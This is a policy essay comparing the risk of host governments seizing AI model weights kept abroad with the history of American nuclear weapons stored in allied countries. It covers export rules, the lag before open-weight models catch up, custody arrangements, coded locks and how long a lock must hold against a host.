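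The same companies could also keep weights in most countries not on the list, provided the site met certain security conditions. China and other countries under an American arms embargo were off limits. If a company from anywhere else applied to hold the weights, BIS would normally refuse. The framework therefore treated a company's nationality as more important than the government of the country where the weights were kept.

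BIS (2025) also limited where a company with blanket approval could place its AI computing power. The company could have no more than 25% outside the listed countries and no more than 7% in any one unlisted country, and an American company had to keep at least half in the United States. These caps would have made it harder for a host to seize enough computers to train a frontier model or serve a large population, but they would not have stopped it from running a seized copy. A company with a million chips could have placed 70,000 in one unlisted country, and about a dozen could hold a one-terabyte model.

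The security conditions were more directly relevant to seizure:

- The weights had to be on dedicated devices that no other organisation used.
- Any connection fast enough to leak the weights within six months had to go through a narrow, closely reviewed interface.
- The server area could have no windows, and the site needed either a constant guard patrol or an intrusion detection system with a 15-minute response time.
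- The company had to have procedures "to address and prevent seizure of chips".

BIS did not explain how a company could prevent a government from seizing chips in its own country. The staffing rules also suggest that BIS was more worried about China than about host states. They barred companies from giving unescorted access to people who had worked for the Chinese government, military or intelligence services, but not to former officers of the host's own services.

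Several companies may share responsibility for a single site. BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) acknowledges that one company may own the building, another may guard it and a third may own the chips, and that applicants might have to obtain written assurances from the others. A host state could pressure whichever company depended most on local staff or business.

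The Commerce Department announced on 13 May 2025 that it would not enforce the framework, which it called "ill-conceived and counterproductive". Companies had been due to start complying with most of it two days later. The department planned to repeal and replace the framework but had not done so a year later. GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a decision by Congress's audit office, found that the framework was still legally in effect and that the department had to submit its non-enforcement policy to Congress.

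The Trump administration preferred to negotiate with individual countries. On 15 May 2025 the Commerce Department announced plans for a campus in Abu Dhabi that would eventually use five gigawatts. The Emirati company G42 would build it, American companies would operate the data centres, and the agreement included guarantees against the diversion of American technology. That November the department allowed G42 and the Saudi company Humain each to buy chips equivalent to up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300s if they met security and reporting requirements. The department did not explain in either announcement what would happen if the host government itself took over a site.

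American operators would give the United States a kind of custody in Abu Dhabi, as the American squadron does at Kleine Brogel. But the operators would be civilians working for private companies, so a host that removed them would face a commercial and diplomatic crisis, whereas attacking the squadron would mean fighting the US military.

Later chip rules have mostly concerned China. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie, BIS began considering some sales to China case by case in January 2026, including Nvidia's H200, subject to checks on customers and remote access. In guidance that May, BIS (2026) told exporters that they still needed licences to supply companies headquartered in China, even though it was not enforcing the wider framework. Controls based on a company's headquarters can keep chips from Chinese companies, but they do little to stop a Gulf or European government that wants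 a model for itself.

Washington can also restrict particular models without a general rule. In June 2026, the Commerce Department cut off foreign users of Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models by sending a letter to that one company, a step that Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls unprecedented. The letter required a licence for any export of the models or any transfer of them within a foreign country, and it covered even access by Anthropic's own foreign employees. The department later withdrew the controls, after what Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* describes as a national security review with the company.

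A similar letter could suddenly prevent the owner of a hosted copy from sending updates or letting local engineers work on the system. The host would still have the machines and perhaps a new reason to take them.

### A single secured site

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes a single facility in the world for developing advanced AI. Member states would require cloud companies to block any training run elsewhere that exceeded a set amount of computation, and would lower the limit as better algorithms reduced the computation needed to train powerful models. The facility would have no connection to the internet, and its scientists would undergo strict background checks and monitoring of their private lives. Members would share the benefits, such as new medicines, without each needing a copy of the model.

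This would leave only one facility to guard, and the proposal would put it somewhere geographically and politically neutral. The government there would still be a host, with the world's only advanced AI project on its territory. It might be weaker than the United States and easier for the other members to deter, but it would gain much more from a seizure than any one of nine hosts whose partners had the same model.

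Hausenloy and colleagues do not address whether governments would agree to the plan. They concede that concentrating research in one institution could slow progress on safety. They suggest that a network of fewer than ten coordinated laboratories might be more practical, with some loss of security and control. If those laboratories were in different countries, each with a copy of the model, the members would again face the risk that any of several hosts could seize its copy.

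A purely national project would avoid foreign hosts. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) considers how the US government might run one, without taking a position on whether it should. Its recommendations include a board of technical experts with legal authority to block the training of new models, and plans for responding to the theft of weights and to an attempt by insiders to seize power.

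### What allies would lose

A model kept in the United States is still within reach of the American government, and allies have their own reasons to fear what that government might do with it, including breaking a joint agreement and keeping the model for itself. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that the Defense Production Act, which lets the president direct private industry for national defence, might allow the government to take over most of the computing power needed for frontier training. The government could then stop private developers from competing with its project without formally nationalising them, although lawyers disagree about whether the law reaches that far.

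Supporters of domestic hosting can reply that allies do not need the weights, because they can use the model over the internet. The 2025 framework left this kind of access open, and remote access gives a foreign government no copy of the weights to seize. But allies keep that access only while the owner's government allows it. In June 2026 Anthropic could not easily comply with an order that applied only to foreign nationals, so it suspended the affected models for all its customers, including Americans.

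*Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis from the British defence research institute RUSI, argues that such interruptions push other countries to develop their own models. The European Commission has proposed measures to expand the EU's cloud and AI capacity, and a group of companies including BAE Systems, Babcock and Thales UK has announced plans for a "fully sovereign" British frontier model. Other countries may turn to open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Singapore's national AI programme is building on Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba, and Huawei is marketing the Chinese model DeepSeek in Africa and Latin America.

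RUSI doubts that most of these efforts will bring full independence, and Europe's shortage of computing power makes it hard to match the best American models. But a country can escape American control with a model that is good enough for its purposes, even if it isn't the best. A similar worry about West Germany led to the Multilateral Force. If keeping American models in the United States leads several allies to build their own, more developers will have valuable weights to protect, and some may protect them less well than the American companies do.

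This drawback would be greatest among the countries that seem least likely to seize a copy. A Gulf monarchy and a long-standing democratic ally may both want a copy, but Aschenbrenner's objection applies mainly to the monarchy. Britain was one of the 18 partners that BIS was prepared to trust with American weights in 2025, yet the June 2026 order applied to British users as it did to all other foreigners.

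## The case that bombs are a poor guide to model copies

The history of American bombs abroad can guide a model's owner only if seizing a model is much like seizing a bomb, and there are good reasons to doubt that it is. Unlike a bomb, which is a single object that its owner can count, lock away and fly home, a model is a file that the host can duplicate. A model is also useful only while it runs, and a better one may overtake it within a year. Most of these differences make a hosted model riskier than a hosted bomb, but it is safer in that it goes out of date quickly.

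### The published debate

The argument over nuclear comparisons is mostly about whether governments could stop dangerous AI from spreading. By 2023, OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman and UN Secretary-General António Guterres had proposed a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civilian nuclear sites. Afina and Lewis replied in *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI* (2023) that the two technologies are too different. Klyman and Piliero added in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* (2024) that tens of firms in many countries develop AI, so its spread is much harder to limit.

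Horowitz and Kahn (2025) make three objections in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*. First, AI is useful across the whole economy, while the most important use of nuclear technology is in weapons. Second, AI needs no ingredient as easy to control as plutonium or enriched uranium. Third, even the oldest, crudest bomb transforms a country's international position, while the value of AI rises gradually with its performance. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel makes a similar point in *The most important question nobody's asking about AI* (2026), comparing AI to industrialisation. He argues that free societies dealt with the dangers of industry by restricting particular weapons and uses, without giving governments control of every factory.

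In January 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, likened selling advanced chips to China to "selling nuclear weapons to North Korea", a comparison that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, later called "lunacy", according to NDTV. Huang argued, in remarks quoted by Tom's Hardware, that a billion people have Nvidia's graphics chips and that he recommends them to his family but would not recommend an atomic bomb to anybody.

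Defenders of the comparison dispute some of these contrasts. Belfield points out that the supply chain for AI chips is more concentrated than the one for nuclear materials. Only one to three companies carry out many of the steps in making the chips, while 6 to 59 manufacturers make each item that the main nuclear export-control group covers. Horowitz and Kahn answer that smugglers have still moved advanced chips to China in large numbers, and that Chinese firms may eventually learn to make their own. An essay from RWTH Aachen, a German university, argues that the line between peaceful and dangerous nuclear technology was never as clear as critics suppose, and that most proliferation crises were disputes over where to draw it. The European Leadership Network, a security think tank, wants experts to adapt the tools of the atomic age for AI.

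*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Hatz concludes that the comparison can be useful even where the technologies differ, because it provides concepts, helps identify policies that are likely to fail and makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss. Finding out why a nuclear policy would not work for AI is also useful.

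Hosts have many more reasons to want a model than a bomb. A Belgian government would have little use for a stolen bomb, but it could use a stolen model in hospitals, tax offices and weapons laboratories. Horowitz and Kahn's first objection to the nuclear comparison therefore applies to hosting as well as to the spread of AI in general, although the comparison might otherwise work for hosting, where the owner knows which government has a copy and where it is.

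### Thefts that leave nothing missing

The American squadron at Kleine Brogel would find a bomb missing from its vault if someone took one, but copying a model's weights would leave the original on the owner's machines, working as before. The owner might learn of the theft only from traces in its security logs, from an informant or from the host's later behaviour, and it could not monitor the stolen copy. NTIA's *Geopolitical Considerations*, part of a 2024 US government report on openly published models, notes that developers cannot tell when or how foreign states use weights that run on those states' own machines.

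Secrecy makes a host harder to deter. Suppose a host values a copy at *V*, expects a penalty *P* if the owner finds out, and puts the chance of discovery at *d*. Taking the copy is worthwhile if *V* is greater than *d* × *P*. For a bomb, *d* is close to 1, so a penalty slightly larger than the bomb's value is enough. If the chance of discovery for a model copy is only one in five, the penalty has to be five times the copy's value.

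A host would also gain more from secretly stealing a model than from secretly stealing a bomb. A bomb deters only enemies who know about it, while the host could use a stolen model to write software or search for weaknesses in foreign networks without anyone outside its government knowing. Meanwhile, the host could stay on good terms with the model's owner and keep receiving new versions.

None of this applies to a host that openly sends in the police, so the difference matters most for hosts that want both the model and the alliance, as most American allies probably do.

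### Taking a model back

The United States has often removed nuclear weapons from a host, and it knows exactly how many it has in each country. If it sent fifteen to a base and brought fifteen back, the host has none left.

Deleting a file gives no such assurance. The owner can wipe or even grind up the drives it knows about, but there may be copies on drives it doesn't know about. Weights can also be kept off computers entirely. *The classified frontier* mentions that someone has printed the weights of GPT-1, an early and very small OpenAI model, as a book. Even an honest host could never prove that it had kept no copy, and suspicion might damage its relations with the owner for years.

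Inspectors could check hardware more easily than copies of a model. Hatz cites Baker, who studied how states verified nuclear arms agreements and thinks AI verification may be manageable if it concentrates on things like chips. An owner that removed all its chips from a host state could count them as they left, but the host might already have or be able to buy the dozen or so chips needed to run one copy of a large model. Hatz also cites Sastry and colleagues, who favour controls on chips but warn that releasing trained weights has no direct nuclear parallel and could undermine those controls.

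An owner that stops trusting a host can withdraw a bomb more reliably than a model. If a friendly government lost an election to a hostile party, the United States could try to fly its bombs out before the new government took office. A model's owner could stop sending updates, but if the old government had secretly made a copy, the new one would inherit it. The owner could make every duplicate useless by destroying the encryption key, but only if the host had only ever held an encrypted copy and nobody in the country had obtained the readable weights.

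### Locks that have to stay open

A bomb can stay locked for decades and still deter an attack, but a model that serves customers around the clock has to keep running. A host would have thousands of hours a year to look for a way to get at the weights, unless special processors could keep them secret even while the model ran.

A hosted copy could be more like a bomb if it were kept only as a reserve. An ally that mainly fears an American cut-off could store an encrypted copy on its soil, with no power or network connection, and arrange for several governments to unlock it together in an emergency. The lock could then stay closed for months at a time. But the owner would have to keep replacing the copy with newer versions, and the ally's officials would have little experience running it when they needed it.

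### The aircraft and the data centre

A bomb needs a suitable aircraft and a trained crew. The United States has some extra protection at Incirlik because its own aircraft would have to fly in to collect the bombs.

Running a model requires advanced chips, a large supply of electricity and skilled staff, and many allies are short of chips. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) found that all of Europe's major publicly reported AI data centres together appeared to have less computing power than one Indiana site that Amazon runs for Anthropic. Australia, Italy and South Korea had no major publicly known concentrations of working AI chips. Italy, which probably hosts more American bombs than any other country, would have struggled to run a stolen frontier model for more than a small part of its population.

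This protection would largely disappear once an owner decided to host a model in Italy. The owner would have to build or rent a data centre there, connect it to the grid and hire people to run it. The United States can store bombs in Turkey without basing bombers there, but a copy of a model cannot serve local customers without chips to run it. A host that seized the site would get the model, the chips and the data centre together, and perhaps some of the staff.

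The owner can still limit the size of the site. Each copy needs about a dozen chips, so a host that seized 120 chips could run only about ten copies at once, which might be plenty for an intelligence service but not for a national economy. The need for equipment therefore makes hosting at a small site safer than it would otherwise be, but makes hosting at a large site riskier than hosting nuclear weapons.

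### How fast a stolen model loses its value

Bombs age slowly. The tritium gas that boosts the explosion in a modern American weapon decays by half about every twelve years, so a state that stole one would eventually have a less reliable weapon unless it could get fresh tritium. But it would still have a nuclear weapon for years, and its neighbours would have to treat it as a nuclear-armed state.

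Models lose their advantage much faster than bombs do, because rival developers catch up and some of them publish their weights for anyone to download. A host gains little by stealing a model if it can get an equally good one for free. A stolen copy therefore gives a host an advantage for roughly as long as the best free models lag behind the best private ones.

The research institute Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that free models had trailed the best private ones by an average of four months since January, on an index that combines many tests. AISI, the British government's AI testing institute, found a gap of four to seven months in hacking skills in July, down from six to ten months for earlier free models. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of its findings, gives a gap of six to seven months for the same kind of skills in October. *How far behind are open models?*, which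 used 17 tests, found that free models were about four to six months behind on tests with public questions and eight to ten months behind on private tests, perhaps because developers can tune their models to questions they have seen.

| Estimate | What it measured | Delay before free models catch up |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General capability | 4 months on average |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking skills | 4–7 months |
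| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking skills | 6–7 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | 9 public tests | 4–6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | 8 private tests | 8–10 months |

The four-month figure may be too low. Epoch AI also put the average gap at 8 points on its index, and it has found that the best models have improved by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that pace, gaining 8 points would take about seven months. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, judged that GLM-5.2, probably the best free model for hacking when it came out in June 2026, was still significantly less capable than the strongest private American models. A reasonable estimate for 2026 is that a stolen frontier model would put a host four to ten months ahead of the models it could download. The advantage would last longer if the owner had sent the host a model that it had not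 yet released.

A stolen model would also become expensive to run compared with newer models that perform equally well. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the price of a given level of performance on tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming has fallen by a factor of about five to ten each year. If a host spent $10 million a year running its stolen copy, others might be able to get the same work done a year later for $1–2 million.

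All this makes hosting safer. A host that seized a copy would probably lose access to later models, and so would exchange a steady supply for a single model that soon fell behind. A copy that lost half its advantage every six months would have only a sixteenth left after two years. This also helps an owner that cannot prove it has recovered a model, since it needs to trust the host for a year or two instead of several decades.

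But a model that has fallen behind can still do everything it could do when it was new. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3, a free Chinese model, had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the fixes, for roughly $1,000 each. It estimated that the model was six to seven months behind the best private ones in hacking. A stolen model loses some of its value as a weapon when defenders get better models, but only if they use them to repair their systems.

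The rapid loss of value also gives a host a reason to act early, when the model is most valuable and the owner has had the least time to find weaknesses in its security. The pattern also might not hold if AI became much more powerful. Horowitz and Kahn accept that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, might give whoever had it first a lasting advantage. In that case, having such a model for a few months could matter more than having a bomb for decades.

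### One file and many workers

A government that seized every bomb at Kleine Brogel would have perhaps fifteen. Each could destroy much of a city, but the government could use each only once, and having them would barely help it build more. A government that seized a model could run as many copies as its chips allowed, set them to work on improving its own AI, and give the file to several other governments while keeping it.

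The host could also change the model, whereas a coded lock on a bomb doesn't have to stop a thief from turning it into a different weapon. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) notes that people who have a model's weights can remove the safeguards that stop it from helping with dangerous requests. NTIA lists military uses for which foreign states could adapt American weights, including recognising targets and coordinating drone swarms.

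This difference makes the worst outcome of hosting a model harder to limit, though a bomb is much more certain to cause a catastrophe if someone uses it. The difference also matters less than it seems, because foreigners can copy some of a model's abilities without its weights. *The classified frontier* describes how Anthropic caught three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, using more than 16 million conversations with its model Claude to train their own. A country with ordinary customer access could do the same. A host that seized the weights would gain only what such an imitation lacks, which may be little for everyday work but a lot for the most dangerous skills.

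### The reply: a host's goodwill

Someone who finds the nuclear comparison useful can accept all six differences and still argue that they don't affect its main lesson. The owner of a bomb in Italy and the owner of a model in Italy both depend on an Italian government that controls the roads, the police and the law. Either owner can make a seizure harder or its consequences worse for Italy, but neither can remove Italy's power over its own territory. The nuclear record may show how governments behave when an ally trusts them with something valuable, and they could behave much the same way with a file as with a bomb.

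Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) supports part of this reply. It warns that even close allies have laws and intelligence services whose aims may differ from American ones. It also argues that, because data centres are expensive to move, a host could gain leverage over American decisions and use it during a diplomatic dispute. The host could do this without copying any model weights. The United States faces a similar difficulty with its bombs, since a host could threaten to close a base and demand something in return for keeping it open.

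Yet Brookings draws its comparison with computer chips made in Taiwan, and other comparisons may fit even better. Mexico nationalised its foreign-owned oil industry in 1938, and Iran did the same in 1951. A data centre abroad is like those oil fields, and unlike Kleine Brogel, in that a private company owns it, civilians run it, and it makes money for whoever controls it. If hosts treat models as Mexico and Iran treated oil, NATO allies' good behaviour towards American bombs would be a misleading guide.

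The reply also assumes that a host's goodwill does not depend on what it is hosting. But if an ally stole the American bombs it looks after, the theft would be obvious and the bombs would be of little practical use to it. A host could copy a model in secret and use it every day, so a government that is completely trustworthy with bombs could still be tempted into copying a model.

### What would show whether the comparison is useful

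Before sending a model abroad, its owner could test whether it would notice a host copying the weights. It could give a team of specialists the powers a host would have, including keys to the building, control of the electricity and the cooperation of some staff, and ask them to copy a worthless set of weights undetected. The nuclear record would be more relevant if the owner almost always noticed, because a host would then face much the same risk of discovery as it does with a bomb. If the team usually succeeded, that record would be little evidence of whether hosts would behave well.

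The usefulness of the comparison also depends on how long free models take to catch up. If they caught up within a few weeks, hosts would have little reason to seize a copy, and the comparison would hardly matter. A stolen model would keep its value more as a bomb does if the delay grew to several years, perhaps because the developers of free models stopped publishing their weights.

Whether the nuclear record is reassuring about models depends partly on why hosts have left American bombs alone. If they mainly feared losing American protection, the same fear might restrain a government with a model on its soil, provided it expected the owner to find out. If American guards and coded locks were the main reason, the record would reassure only an owner whose model was equally well protected.

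## Do locks on nuclear weapons stop a host or only delay it?

In the 1960s, the United States began fitting coded locks to its nuclear weapons in Europe. The locks made a stolen weapon much harder to use, but the officials who ordered them knew that a determined government might eventually get past them. Whether a delay is enough depends on what the United States could do in the meantime.

### Custody before the locks

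American law barred foreign governments from possessing an American nuclear weapon but did not mention "custody". Secretary of State John Foster Dulles introduced that word in December 1957, when he offered the allies a stockpile of warheads. NATO's military headquarters took custody to mean that an ally would have to use force to get a weapon without permission. It never specified how much force, so a single guard could satisfy the definition.

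President Eisenhower was willing to give allies control of the weapons for all practical purposes, while the United States kept "titular possession only".

How much control Americans actually kept depended on how quickly a weapon had to be ready. For slower weapons, such as the short-range Honest John rocket, the American custodian held back an essential part of the warhead until an order to fire arrived. A host that overran the site would also have needed to find that part.

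Lord Belstead, a British minister, told the House of Lords that Britain had owned and manned the 60 Thor missiles in England, apart from a small American force that looked after the warheads (Hansard, 1983). These missiles had to be ready sooner, and removing a part once the warheads were on would have delayed a launch too much, so American custody depended mainly on the second key. Time magazine described newspaper photographs of an American major with the keys around his neck, and of the switch they operated, which had positions marked "War" and "Peace".

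The key prevented a British crew from launching by mistake or on London's orders alone. It did much less to stop a crew willing to take it from the major by force, although some earlier launch steps also required Americans.

Aircraft on quick-reaction alert were a bigger problem. In January 1960 NATO's supreme commander decided to keep some allied aircraft ready to take off within 15 minutes with American nuclear bombs already attached, and the procedures took effect that July. In 1958 the Defense Department had assured Congress that the nuclear parts of the weapons would stay separate from the aircraft and missiles, and Congress had relaxed the law partly on that basis.

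Officials and lawmakers disagreed about when the United States lost custody of a bomb loaded on an ally's aircraft. Senator Clinton Anderson, who chaired Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, thought it was sharing custody as soon as the bomb was on the aircraft. Representative Chet Holifield thought it kept custody until the aircraft took off. The Defense and State Departments maintained that the arrangements were lawful and that the president could let the aircraft take off if an enemy attack was imminent.

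### What the committee found in 1960

Holifield led a group from the committee to Europe in November and December 1960. They visited 15 nuclear weapon installations in eight countries, with the Los Alamos physicist Harold Agnew as a consultant. According to a well-known story about the trip, they found an aircraft at a German airfield with a German pilot in the cockpit and live nuclear weapons on board, guarded by a young American with a carbine. When they asked the sentry what he would do if the pilot suddenly tried to take off, he said he would shoot the pilot, and Agnew told him to shoot the bomb.

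The group's secret report, which reached President Kennedy early in 1961, described American custody as a fiction. It argued that the alert aircraft probably broke the law against foreign possession, and that the Defense Department had made agreements with allies without telling Congress. Its recommendations included:

- coded locks on all American nuclear weapons in NATO Europe
- at least two American guards with every weapon in transit, whatever the host provided
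- American vehicles to evacuate warheads in an emergency, and American equipment to destroy them if necessary
- a separate American communications network, in case allied governments hesitated in a crisis

The report also opposed a plan to put 15 Jupiter missiles in Turkey, because the sites would be vulnerable and the country was politically unstable. It suggested giving submarine-based missiles to NATO instead.

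At a closed hearing of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy (1962) that September, Holifield told General Lyman Lemnitzer, NATO's incoming supreme commander, that the United States had in practice handed the weapons over to friendly nations and kept only "token custody". At one base, the Americans had relied on commercial and local telephone lines to reach NATO's commander in Paris. Holifield said Agnew had suggested an electronic lock under American control to protect against a seizure or a "Colonel's Revolt".

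The members seem to have worried less about the allied governments then in power than about who might replace them. Holifield pointed out that gunmen had recently fired seven bullets through President de Gaulle's car, and that nobody knew who would govern France if he died. A guard or a treaty might be enough while a government was friendly, but the United States needed something that would still work if that government suddenly changed.

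### Kennedy's order and its limits

In May 1961 Kennedy approved more nuclear deployments for American forces but not for allied ones. He let the allied deployments resume in April 1962 and ordered urgent work on locks. The National Security Archive, a research institute that publishes declassified documents, says the locks were meant to prevent "an Ally Seizing a Weapon" or "a Psychotic Attempt to Fire One".

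The Joint Chiefs of Staff were less enthusiastic about the locks, arguing that no single device could make weapons both safer and quicker to use, and that those in Europe were already safe enough. Lemnitzer told the committee that in a nuclear war an enemy might destroy the headquarters that held the codes, leaving American troops with weapons they couldn't fire. Even Holifield, who had pushed for the locks, opposed putting them on weapons aboard American ships, which no foreigner could reach.

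Kennedy decided in favour of the broadest programme on 6 June 1962. His order, the White House's *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO* (1962), came with a memo from his science adviser, Jerome Wiesner. Wiesner listed four things a lock might do, from the easiest to the hardest:

1. Stop one mentally ill person from setting off a weapon.
2. Meet the legal and political requirements for American control.
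3. Prevent American or allied forces from using weapons without permission in a crisis or in battle.
4. Make a weapon useless to an organised group or a foreign power that had seized it by force.

Wiesner thought the locks then available would greatly help with the first and third. But he told Kennedy that they could not fully achieve the fourth until engineers could make a weapon destroy itself if someone tried to bypass its lock. Kennedy therefore knew when he ordered the locks that they might not stop a host.

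The cheapest of Wiesner's five options, at $2.9 million, covered only the Jupiter missiles in Turkey and Italy and the bombs for allied aircraft normally on alert. Kennedy chose the most expensive, at about $23 million, which covered weapons for both American and allied forces in NATO and had a target date of August 1964. The National Security Council's *Assignment of Highest National Priority to Project PAL* (March 1963) put the project at the top of the government's priorities.

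OpEdNews' *The U.S. Nuclear Presence*, which reposts a history of these debates, quotes an official named Pender who thought the locks could be useful even if they could not prevent a seizure. They would "probably remove the primary motive" for seizing a weapon, because the host could not fire it.

This argument works best for a host that wants a bomb immediately, perhaps because it is at war and its ally won't help. It works less well for a government that wants nuclear weapons of its own and can wait a few years. It does not apply to a government that wants a bargaining chip, because even a locked bomb would be valuable in a trade.

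### How the locks improved

The earliest locks were mechanical and had three digits. Later ones had longer codes and could also disable the weapon. The public record describes roughly six kinds:

| Type | Code | Main features |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanical combination lock | 3 digits, later 4 | Two people could each hold half of the 4-digit code |
| Category A | 4 digits | Electromechanical lock for missiles, which crews opened with a portable device |
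| Category B | 4 digits | Similar lock for bombs, which some crews could open from the cockpit; later versions limited wrong guesses |
| Category C | 6 digits | Disabled the weapon after too many wrong codes |
| Category D | 6 digits | Different codes for unlocking, training and disabling; one code could unlock a group of weapons |
| Category F | 12 digits | Similar to Category D, with a much longer code |

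Limiting the number of guesses makes a code much harder to break by trial and error. Someone who could try one code every ten seconds would get through all 10,000 four-digit codes in about 28 hours. Finding a six-digit code this way would take up to 116 days, and trying every twelve-digit code would take more than 300,000 years. If a six-digit lock disabled the weapon after ten wrong guesses, a person guessing at random would have a 1 in 100,000 chance of unlocking it.

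A host with skilled engineers would more likely try to bypass the lock than guess the code. Scientists at the Lawrence Livermore laboratory began working on this problem in 1961. They gave up on building an indestructible lock and looked for a way to make the weapon unusable if anyone tampered with it. By 1964 they had shown that this could work, and engineers later built the feature into weapons with Category D and F locks. A weapon disabled this way has to go back to a factory before it can work again.

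This came close to the self-destruction that Wiesner had said was necessary. A host can keep working on an ordinary lock until it succeeds, but if a failed attempt disables the weapon, the host is left with a broken bomb that it may not know how to repair.

The improved locks were slow to reach the weapons in Europe. In 1974, when a dispute between two NATO members turned violent, the US Secretary of Defense learned that many of the short-range nuclear weapons still had no coded locks. Fitting them all took about two more years. In 1981, almost twenty years after Kennedy's order, about half of the American nuclear weapons in Europe still had mechanical locks. Kristensen and colleagues report that the most modern locks have electronic codes of 6 or 12 digits and disable the weapon after too many wrong attempts.

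### The dispute over 00000000

A lock is of little use if everyone near the weapon knows the code. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer who became a nuclear security researcher, said that for about fifteen years everyone near some American missiles knew the code, because it was eight zeros.

Kristensen and colleagues apply Blair's claim to PALs in general, in a passage on American weapons in Europe. But Blair (2015) explains that he was referring to Minuteman, a long-range missile kept in underground silos in the United States. Foreign governments had no access to the missiles' control panels. The Department of Defense's *Permissive link for Minuteman* (1963) also shows that officials put off deciding whether to fit Minuteman with PALs until they had seen a feasibility study.

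Blair's evidence comes mainly from Air Force manuals. According to the 1973 manual, the code switches on the launch panel would normally be set to 00000000, and the launch checklist had no step for entering anything else. The 1978 manual added a step for entering an unlock code. According to the Strategic Air Command's official history for 1977, the Air Force made this change because it wanted to let one crew member sleep while the other stayed on duty. It therefore removed the code from the control centre and arranged for headquarters to send it with the launch order.

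When the House Armed Services Committee asked about the claim, the Air Force denied that crews had ever used a code of eight zeros to enable a Minuteman missile, according to Nextgov's *Pentagon Insists Nuclear Missile Launch Code Was Never '00000000'* (2014). The Air Force may have meant that the zeros were a default setting and not a code. But Blair seems to be right on the important point, since the official history confirms that until 1977 the crews already had everything they needed to launch.

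Blair's evidence shows that officers may undermine a safeguard if they think it will slow them down in a war, though it does not show that any bomb in Europe had such a code. The White House memo also allowed for weakening the safeguard in Europe to save time. Wiesner assured Kennedy that, if necessary, commanders could give the code to the American custodian at the site, which would make the weapons as quick to use as before. A host that captured that custodian might then get the code as well as the bomb. Today, however, officers in charge of individual weapons reportedly do not have the codes.

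### Vaults, guards and removal by air

A host would have to reach the bombs before it could work on the locks. *Are Nuclear Weapons Stored in Turkey Under Threat?* (Rofer, 2016) describes the usual layers of protection. Rofer, who worked at Los Alamos for 35 years, wrote it after the coup attempt in Turkey. A base has an outer fence, which the host's troops probably guard, and more fences and guards around the sensitive areas inside. The vaults probably need keys or codes to open. Without a trolley, it would take two or three people to move each bomb, while guards with orders to shoot to kill tried to stop them.

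These layers work better against thieves than against a host. The troops at the outer fence answer to the host government, so they would be on its side in a seizure. Thieves might not know which vaults hold bombs, since Kleine Brogel, for example, has 11 shelters with vaults, far more than it needs for its bombs. The Belgian air force works there every day and might know much better where the bombs are.

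The host would still have to get past the American munitions squadron, which is too small to hold off a national army for long, but an attack on it would alert Washington almost immediately. The squadron might also be able to disable the bombs before losing them, if it had the means and got the order in time. The United States planned for something like this during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, before the Jupiter missiles in Turkey had coded locks. On Kennedy's orders, the Joint Chiefs told the American commander there to destroy the missiles if anyone tried to launch them without the president's permission.

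Flying the bombs out would be safer than fighting over them. The C-17A is the only transport aircraft authorised to move the US Air Force's nuclear weapons, and several European bases have recently added parking areas for it near their nuclear shelters. Kristensen and colleagues think the new area at Volkel in the Netherlands is probably meant to let crews bring weapons in and take them out quickly.

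But a C-17A needs a runway and permission to cross the host's airspace. A hostile government could block the runway with a few trucks. Removal by air is therefore most useful while the host is still friendly. The committee's 1960 proposal for American evacuation vehicles had the same weakness, because the host also controls the roads.

### How long a lock has to hold

Rofer thinks that a group that got a bomb off the base might be able to defeat its lock "within weeks or months", but that determined and well-equipped pursuers would probably catch them first. The lock would therefore be useful even if it only delayed the group.

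This reasoning leads to a simple rule, similar to one that engineers use when they design alarms and barriers. Let *D* be the time the host needs to turn a seized bomb into a usable weapon, *N* the time the United States needs to notice the seizure, and *R* the time it then needs to recover or destroy the bomb. The lock works if

*D* > *N* + *R*.

For a nuclear bomb, *N* is probably minutes or hours, because the host would have to overcome American guards. Most of the uncertainty is about *D* and *R*. The numbers in this table are only illustrative:

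| Situation | Delay from the lock (*D*) | Time to notice (*N*) | Time to respond (*R*) | Does the lock work? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thieves escape with a bomb and the host helps to find them | 6 weeks | 1 hour | 1 week | Yes |
| A host seizes a bomb and the United States uses force | 6 weeks | 1 hour | 3 weeks | Yes |
| A host seizes a bomb and the United States relies on sanctions | 6 weeks | 1 hour | 6 months | No |
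| The bomb disables itself, the host cannot easily rebuild it, and the United States relies on sanctions | 3 years | 1 hour | 6 months | Yes |

The same lock can therefore be good enough against thieves but not against a government. A government could work openly in its own laboratories, and only a foreign army would pursue it, if anyone did. Rofer's estimate applies only to thieves; she leaves aside a seizure by the Turkish government, partly because the relevant information is classified.

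The United States also has to plan without knowing *D*. Suppose it thinks any delay between 2 and 12 weeks is equally likely, and that it would notice a seizure at once. If it needed 4 weeks to respond, there would be a 20% chance that the host would have a working weapon first. If it needed 8 weeks, the chance would be 60%. Responding a week sooner would reduce the risk as much as a lock that held for a week longer.

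Attacking a NATO ally would be extraordinary, and an American president might spend months trying to avoid it. If sanctions and threats failed and the United States was never willing to use force, *R* would have no upper limit. Any lock that only delayed the host would then eventually fail.

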